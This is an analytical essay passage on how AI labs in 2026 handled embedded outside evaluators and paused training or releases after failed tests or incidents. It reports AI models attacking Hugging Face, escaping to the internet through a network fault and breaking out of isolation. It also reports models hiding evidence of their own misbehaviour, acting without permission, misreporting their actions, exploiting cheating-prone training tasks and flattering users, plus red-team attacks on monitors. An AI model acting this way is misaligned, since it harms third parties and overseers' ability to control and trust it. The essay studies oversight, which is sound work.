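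Goodfire's independence is harder to judge. OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, according to a report that thezvi cites, and Goodfire turned the idea down, which suggests that it values its independence. Still, Goodfire helps OpenAI's researchers improve their models, which makes it closer to a contractor than an inspector, and its work can be valuable without being an independent check.

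### The dismissals at OpenAI

By mid-October OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. According to thezvi, OpenAI's stated reason was that they had shared information inappropriately while working with outsiders on safety.

One of the researchers, Mikita Balesni, wrote that in the week he left, he watched outside auditors negotiate with OpenAI for small improvements in access. He had asked colleagues why they were having such conversations, since Altman had already promised employee-like access. In November all three researchers said that the terms of the new programme made it easy for OpenAI to hide whatever it wanted, and that the company was retreating from Altman's commitment.

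In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) argues that the dismissals show the danger of self-regulation. Koch helps people at AI companies speak out about wrongdoing, so he approaches the case from the employees' side. Outsiders cannot decide between the two accounts without knowing what the researchers shared and whether they had permission to share it. A company is entitled to dismiss someone who gives away secrets, even to a well-meaning evaluator, but it could also use a vague secrecy rule to remove critics.

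Whoever is right, other employees know that three colleagues who worked on an outside investigation lost their jobs over information they had shared. Some will now be slower to approach Apollo, particularly if Apollo may have to tell OpenAI about the conversation. METR's October proposal that developers allow private interviews with staff would partly address this. A clear written rule on what staff may tell evaluators, with protection for anyone who follows it, would help more.

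### Scarce skill and real secrets

The companies have good reasons for some of these limits, one being that few outsiders can do the work. OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous its freely downloadable gpt-oss models could become if someone retrained them for harm. It asked outsiders to review its method instead of repeating the experiment, explaining that the necessary infrastructure and expertise are uncommon outside the major laboratories. Even this limited role was useful, because the reviewers' suggestions changed the experiment.

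Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has also said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR's investigation of the attack on her company shows why. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher from another safety non-profit, worked at OpenAI for six days, having first been invited for two, Mother Jones reports. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand, and acknowledged that the field lacks good ways to understand what large groups of AI agents are doing.

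More access would only partly have solved that problem. On a longer visit, the team could have checked more of the agents' work, but it would still have needed better methods. A shortage of experts also makes conflicts of interest harder to avoid, because people who understand the laboratories' systems have often worked at a laboratory or hope to.

Trade secrets are a legitimate concern too. Details of how a company trains its models can be worth billions of dollars to a competitor, and every organization that holds them is another target for thieves. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later searched METR's public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but a laboratory could reasonably worry that a similar theft might expose an unreleased model.

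This supports secure rooms, company laptops and narrow redactions, but it does little to justify stopping an evaluator from saying that a safeguard failed. It is harder to decide what to disclose when the confidential information is itself the evidence, for instance when a new training method seems to have made a model more deceptive. METR's terms at Anthropic handle this fairly well, because METR can tell readers that a redaction weakens its case.

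### Six people and the bank examiners

UA.News reports that Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the examiners whom regulators place inside the largest banks. Inspectors who work in a company's offices and keep its secrets can still be useful, despite a common objection, and governments have long accepted this arrangement in banking.

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the comparison with bank examiners works against Anthropic. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Large banks have teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and decades of experience with the procedures. Six people with employee-level access have as many documents to deal with as an employee does, and they also have to design their own tests. Krell expects them to find real problems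 in the areas they reach, but he expects the rest to go unexamined.

He is right if an audit means vouching for the whole company, but small teams can test particular claims. In March 2026 a single METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Two researchers did much the same at OpenAI that summer. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends this approach, in which the developer states its safety claims and evaluators try to confirm or refute them. One counterexample can refute the claim that a monitor catches all serious misconduct, and one person may be able to find it.

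A small team can also check a random sample of records, within the limits set by the rule of three. A sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including an example of a problem that affects 1% of records, but only about a 0.3% chance if the problem affects one in 100,000.

The calculation works only if the evaluators draw the sample themselves from a complete set of records. If the developer selects the documents, 300 clean ones are weak evidence about the rest. Interviews with approved staff have the same limitation. METR's broad access at Anthropic therefore helps more here than a larger team would under OpenAI's terms. Even complete access may not be enough for long. METR warned in October that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of their own misbehaviour, so evaluators also need to check the tools that produce the records.

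The banking comparison is weakest on legal power. METR is inside Anthropic because Anthropic invited it, whereas American bank examiners work for public agencies. A bank cannot choose its regulator's staff, limit them to six weeks or decide which employees they may question. Banks' fees fund much of this supervision, which shows that inspectors can be funded by industry and still be independent when the company paying cannot withhold the fee or pick the inspector.

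METR can publish most of its findings, whereas bank examiners' findings are usually confidential. Publishing them partly makes up for METR's lack of legal power, because customers, journalists and legislators can respond to what it reports.

A government could supervise AI laboratories more like banks without an enormous workforce. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier laboratories. Fifty resident examiners at each would be 250 people, far fewer than bank supervision employs, although finding 250 with the right skills would be hard. The examiners would also need the power to make a company act. Bank examiners had seen many of Silicon Valley Bank's weaknesses, but the bank had not fixed them before it collapsed in March 2023. It had 31 open supervisory findings at the time, about three times as many as similar banks.

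## Do laboratories stop when their own tests fail?

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each kept a model from the public because of what the company's own tests had found, and both halted some training. Test results mostly delayed releases, while training usually stopped only after an incident. The companies decided how long to stop, except once, when the US government decided for Anthropic. An AI developer could also ignore a bad test result, much as Silicon Valley Bank left known weaknesses unfixed.

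| Case | What prompted it | What stopped | How long | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Users' complaints | Use of the update | For good, starting three days after release | The update itself |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Capability tests | General release | About four months | Much of a lead of several months, by Amodei's account |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | A government order | All use | 19 days | Every customer lost access |
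| OpenAI's training, summer 2026 | An incident, then tests of Astra | Some reinforcement learning | Two weeks; until 28 August for the largest run | "Great cost and delays", with no figure |
| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | Capability tests | Parts of development and release | Several weeks | A later launch |
| Anthropic's training and evaluations, August 2026 | Incidents | Outside hacking evaluations and riskier training tasks | Several weeks for the training tasks | No figure |
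| OpenAI's training, September 2026 | An incident | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | 11 days | No figure |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Alignment tests | Release | For good | An October launch |
| Anthropic's next model, November 2026 | Neither a failed test nor an incident, according to Anthropic | Pre-training | At least six weeks | Ground lost to rivals, by Amodei's account |

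### Models held back after tests

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it would not release the model to the public. Mythos could find unknown flaws in software and turn them into working attacks with little human help. thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, compares the decision with OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 in 2019, but notes that OpenAI acted on a general worry, whereas Anthropic responded to a specific ability. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos to roughly 50 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar.

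Amodei later said he had planned a wide release for February but delayed it four months to build safeguards, according to a Russian news report, *Anthropic отложила широкий доступ к Mythos на четыре месяца из-за рисков кибератак* (2026). Anthropic widely released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with extra protections, on 9 June. thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, estimates that these protections at first interrupted about 5% of ordinary requests and passed them to a weaker model. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" because of the delay.

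Some observers suspected other motives. Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* asks whether "most dangerous" had become a way of advertising "most powerful", and whether Anthropic lacked the chips to offer Mythos to everyone. R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* (2026) says a shortage of computing power probably played a part, since OpenAI had just closed its video generator, Sora, to free up chips. A shortage would explain a small launch, but it explains less well the filters that annoyed paying customers two months later, or the $100 million in credits that came with Project Glasswing. Still, if scarce chips made the decision easier, Anthropic might decide differently when it has plenty.

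OpenAI also delayed parts of its work on Astra after tests could not rule out Critical hacking ability. On 18 August a significant number of the paused jobs were still waiting to move to safer systems, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work first. It released Astra on 3 September. Its announcement two days earlier gave no original launch date, so outsiders cannot tell how late the model was.

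The best evidence that a developer will act on a failed test is OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that, in OpenAI's tests, the model sometimes carried on without asking for permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. It had become less inclined to give up on hard tasks, but Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between this persistence and staying within limits. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes her as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

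OpenAI reportedly cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra's release without waiting for anyone outside the company to be harmed. It acted on tests of the model's conduct, which is harder to measure than its abilities. It planned to keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, find the cause of the problem and reward better behaviour in training, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. It therefore gave up only a launch and some of the later training, not the pre-training. By 1 December, the UK's AI Security Institute had already tested GPT-6.2 Astra.

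Outside scientists welcomed the decision, with reservations. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford, quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, wanted independent oversight of such choices. He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests where a fault appeared may not remove the cause. OpenAI's plan for the base model carries a real risk of this, which new tests that the model had not trained on would help to detect. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, thought OpenAI was right but noted that it had not released enough information to show how likely the model was to cause harm.

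OpenAI has never published an overall pass mark for alignment, so its staff decided where "the bar" was. The timing may also have made the company stricter than it would otherwise have been, because news of the decision came three days after OpenAI had disclosed that another model had got onto the internet during training.

### Training halted after incidents

OpenAI's summer pause came after its agents attacked Hugging Face. The company first barred frontier models in its research clusters from any work that could run code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a limited way to run code, then checked the remaining jobs one at a time. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.

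Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI kept working on customer products and other research during the pause, and was running smaller training jobs by 18 August. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August, and OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experiments on 1 September. The company gave both the attack and the early tests of Astra as reasons for slowing down, so the tests partly explain the longer hold.

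OpenAI stopped a training run in September because the model, which was supposed to be offline, exploited a network fault on the 20th and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitor raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but staff took about two and a half hours more to stop the run. The company's August rules gave them 30 minutes to clear a serious alarm or pause the work. Unless the monitor had given this alarm a lower priority, staff took about five times as long as the rules allowed.

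OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models and using them with tools. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, although OpenAI did not announce this until 23 October.

OpenAI used the pause to have teams of AI agents attack its own defences. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found previously unknown software flaws and badly configured services that let them break out of isolation, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI might have missed these if it had repaired only the fault from 20 September and carried on. It is less clear whether 11 days were enough. In October, METR and Redwood Research said they had not verified OpenAI's repairs to separate weaknesses they had found in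 its monitoring that summer.

Anthropic halted some work after breaches by its models. It paused external hacking evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused internal ones. It also stopped training unreleased models on its riskier reinforcement learning tasks for several weeks while it built a system to detect and block escape attempts. By 31 August most of this training had resumed, but some tasks still needed human review.

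Companies' public positions on pausing are a poor guide to what they are doing. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, calls Anthropic the second of the leading laboratories to reveal such a pause. Two weeks before revealing it, Anthropic said that its most capable models needed no pause if its safeguards were in place, although some of its training had probably already stopped. The two statements are compatible, because Anthropic halted certain tasks and not all training of those models, but anyone who relied on the earlier one would have been misled.

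Public complaints can also make a company reverse a release. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them far too readily. After users complained, OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after its release. The update had passed OpenAI's tests, and users in a small trial had liked it. Some expert testers had felt before the release that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and relied on the good scores over the testers' impressions.

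OpenAI also suspended its staff's access to a long-running model earlier in 2026, after the model got around restrictions in ways the company's tests had missed. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI made the first version of its new controls deliberately cautious and later adjusted them to reduce unnecessary interruptions. The adjustment is reasonable if those interruptions were unnecessary, but a company under pressure to work faster may start to judge more and more interruptions unnecessary.

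### Stopping before a serious failure

Anthropic stopped work twice without waiting for a serious incident. By the spring of 2026 it was producing new training tasks faster than it could check them, and some of the tasks rewarded cheating. In April it froze all changes to the tasks for about a month. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the tasks in use and put them back into use only after repairing them.

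The same month, the company began a wider effort to improve its security. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its usual work, and most had done so by early summer. This resembles a small pause with a condition for ending it, but outsiders could not see the criteria or check whether the teams had met them.

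During the effort, human reviewers wrongly dismissed some alarms about bad training tasks, so those tasks stayed in use. The effort also did not cover outside evaluations, where the breaches disclosed in July had happened.

The delay Amodei announced on 30 November is the only case in the record where a company postponed the start of a large pre-training run. Anthropic moved the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the decision and that he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied in January. Mynavi News reports that small-scale research continued. Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others.

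Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or will see the run begin. That is a serious weakness, but there is some independent reason to believe in the delay, because Anthropic had disclosed it on 26 October in its share prospectus, where a false statement could have legal consequences. Anthropic said there that it had postponed the run by more than a month to guard against theft of the weights. By Tech Trenches' account, the prospectus did not give better alignment as a reason, so the public has only Amodei's word that it was one.

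Amodei considers a six-week delay substantial because American laboratories are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, but index funds had to buy them the same day, so the rise is weak evidence that investors didn't mind the delay.

### Why Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5

A government order, rather than Anthropic's own tests, took Fable 5 offline three days after its launch. On 12 June 2026 the US Department of Commerce ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those on its own staff. Anthropic's *Statement on US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explained that it had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying.

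Gold (2026) explains in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that the government acted after Amazon reported a way around Fable's safeguards, which Amazon said gave users the abilities of Mythos. Anthropic replied that the method was simple and that other companies' public models had similar weaknesses. According to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026), the Department of Commerce lifted the order on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models and deal with them. Fable 5 returned for everyone the next day. Mythos 5 returned only for vetted American organizations, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026).

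Anthropic had judged its safeguards good enough and did not think the reported weakness justified a suspension, so this case does not show that the company stops when its safeguards fail. It may have been right, if the method revealed nothing that rival models would not. But the disagreement shows that a developer and an outside authority can reach opposite decisions about the same fault.

### A weaker promise and a busy autumn

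In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its policy pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, because it did not want to stop alone, PC Gamer reported. Amodei says he had first planned to release Mythos that same month. Although it had dropped the pledge, Anthropic held back Mythos, its best model, for four months.

That is a point in Anthropic's favour, but the company could wait without falling behind the models its rivals had released, because Mythos led on 17 of the 18 benchmarks Anthropic reported. The old pledge would have been most useful if a competitor had been selling an equally strong model while Anthropic's safeguards were not ready, because waiting would then have been harder. Anthropic has not faced that choice in public since it dropped the pledge.

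Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, thinks the companies helped create the race they now cite as an excuse. He argued that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law, according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*, which summarizes an Axios report.

The companies kept releasing new models while they called for a slowdown. Amodei published his first essay on pacing on 12 September 2026. Ten days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Sol. Freedom Bunker (2026) counts four Gemini 4 models from Google between mid-October and 18 November. On 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and gave Mythos 5.2 to vetted organizations. Dianne Penn, who leads product management for Anthropic's research, said, "We called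 for pacing, not pausing." By the end of November, Amodei said Anthropic was holding back new frontier releases until it could detect misuse better.

Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) says of the two companies that "neither is stopping". That is true, but releasing a model shows a lack of restraint only if the model had failed its tests or the tests were inadequate. According to Axios, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued on X that pacing means laboratories giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than observing a fixed delay. By her standard, a company can release models often and still act responsibly.

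The larger problem is that outsiders mostly learn about tests that led a developer to change something. A company may announce that it has shelved a model, but it has no reason to announce that it ignored a bad result. The known cases show that developers can stop, but outsiders cannot tell how often developers stop when they should, because they do not know how many tests failed.

### How competition discourages testing

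A simple example from game theory shows why a developer might cut its testing even if it would prefer a careful industry. The numbers are illustrative and measure only how well each developer does for itself. Each cell lists A's result first.

| | B tests fully | B cuts testing |
|---|---|---|
| A tests fully | 10, 10 | 4, 12 |
| A cuts testing | 12, 4 | 6, 6 |

If B tests fully, A gets 10 by testing and 12 by cutting. If B cuts, A gets 4 by testing and 6 by cutting. Cutting therefore earns A an extra 2 whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both cut and get 6 each, although they would have got 10 each if both had tested.

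Now suppose a developer that cuts its testing expects a penalty of 3. Cutting then earns 9 instead of 12 if the other developer tests, and 3 instead of 6 if it doesn't. Testing still earns 10 or 4, so it is better in both cases. Any expected penalty above 2 has this effect.

The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it. If a regulator fines one offender in four, the fine has to be more than 8. If it fines one in 100, the fine has to be more than 200. If nobody can tell who cut their testing, no fine is large enough, which is why outside access matters so much. The penalty must also apply to both developers. If a penalty of 3 applies only to A, B will still cut its testing and A will test, so B will get 12 and A will get 4. American companies fear this result if a law binds them but not their Chinese competitors.

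Developers may also restrain each other without a law, because they compete over many models. Suppose each developer tests fully until the other cuts testing, then cuts its own in every later round. The first to cut gains 2 in that round but loses 4 in each later round, getting 6 instead of 10. If it values each round at a fraction d of the one before, its later losses are worth 4d/(1 − d) at the time it cuts, which is more than the gain of 2 if d is greater than one third.

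Two patient developers could both keep testing if each could see what the other was doing. The arrangement is fragile if one of them thinks the next model will decide the race, because that developer then cares little about later rounds. It is also harder to maintain among five or ten developers, because one that cuts testing can lead the others to do the same.

Unregulated developers don't always cut their testing, although the example implies they do. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic held back Mythos. Companies evidently have private reasons to be careful, such as avoiding lawsuits and keeping staff. An incident strengthens those reasons because regulators, customers and employees start paying attention. That may be why incidents halted training more often than test results did.

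### Amodei's "race to the top"

Amodei accepts that competition can make companies careless, but he thinks it can also make them more careful. He calls this the "race to the top", meaning that a company can adopt a good practice and use the market to make others follow. He does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

Amodei's main example is hiring. When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few people do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have the same effect. He admits that this works best for a company in the lead, and that staying in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

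Applied to the two developers, Amodei's claim is that losing recruits and customers can amount to a penalty of more than 2, even without a regulator. He gives no figures, and in his account of hiring he calls the practice only "X", so the evidence for his claim has to come from what companies have done.

Some good practices did spread. Anthropic published its scaling policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed with its own framework that December, and at the Seoul summit in 2024 a larger group of companies promised to publish theirs. After Anthropic restricted Mythos to selected partners, OpenAI planned a similarly limited release for a hacking product, and it later restricted Astra's most advanced hacking abilities. Altman also matched Amodei's promise on embedded evaluators, although OpenAI's terms turned out to be weaker. This doesn't prove that Anthropic's example was the cause, since the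 companies faced the same dangers at about the same time.

There is also some evidence that staff care. When OpenAI announced its August pause, several senior people who worked on safety and ethics had recently left. Andrew Freedman, head of the safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more OpenAI researchers would have left without the pause.

The evidence about customers is weaker. Atlas Daily reports that Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download chart after the company refused demands from the Pentagon. But that dispute was public, and few customers will ever know whether a company tested a model for three weeks or one.

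Rivals have been slower to copy the more expensive practices. Meta released its Muse Spark model the day after Anthropic announced that it was withholding Mythos. This is weak evidence against Amodei, because Muse Spark ranked only fourth on a leading capability index and may not have posed the same danger. Google's autumn releases are somewhat better evidence, because they came after Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down.

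The pause pledge is the hardest case for his theory. Anthropic adopted this responsible practice early, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had written their own versions by 2024. If recruits and customers had rewarded it enough, competitors would have strengthened their versions and Anthropic could have kept its own. Instead, OpenAI loosened its rules in 2025, and Anthropic dropped its pledge the next year because it did not trust others to stop.

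The race to the top therefore seems to work for practices that require companies to give up much less than a place at the frontier, such as publishing a framework or inviting evaluators on terms the company controls. It has not yet produced a firm promise to stop training. Anthropic's six-week delay offers a new test of the theory. METR's staff inside the company may be able to confirm when the run starts and whether the work on security and alignment was finished. If OpenAI or Google then postpones a large run without an incident forcing it to, Amodei will have much better evidence for the theory than he has now.
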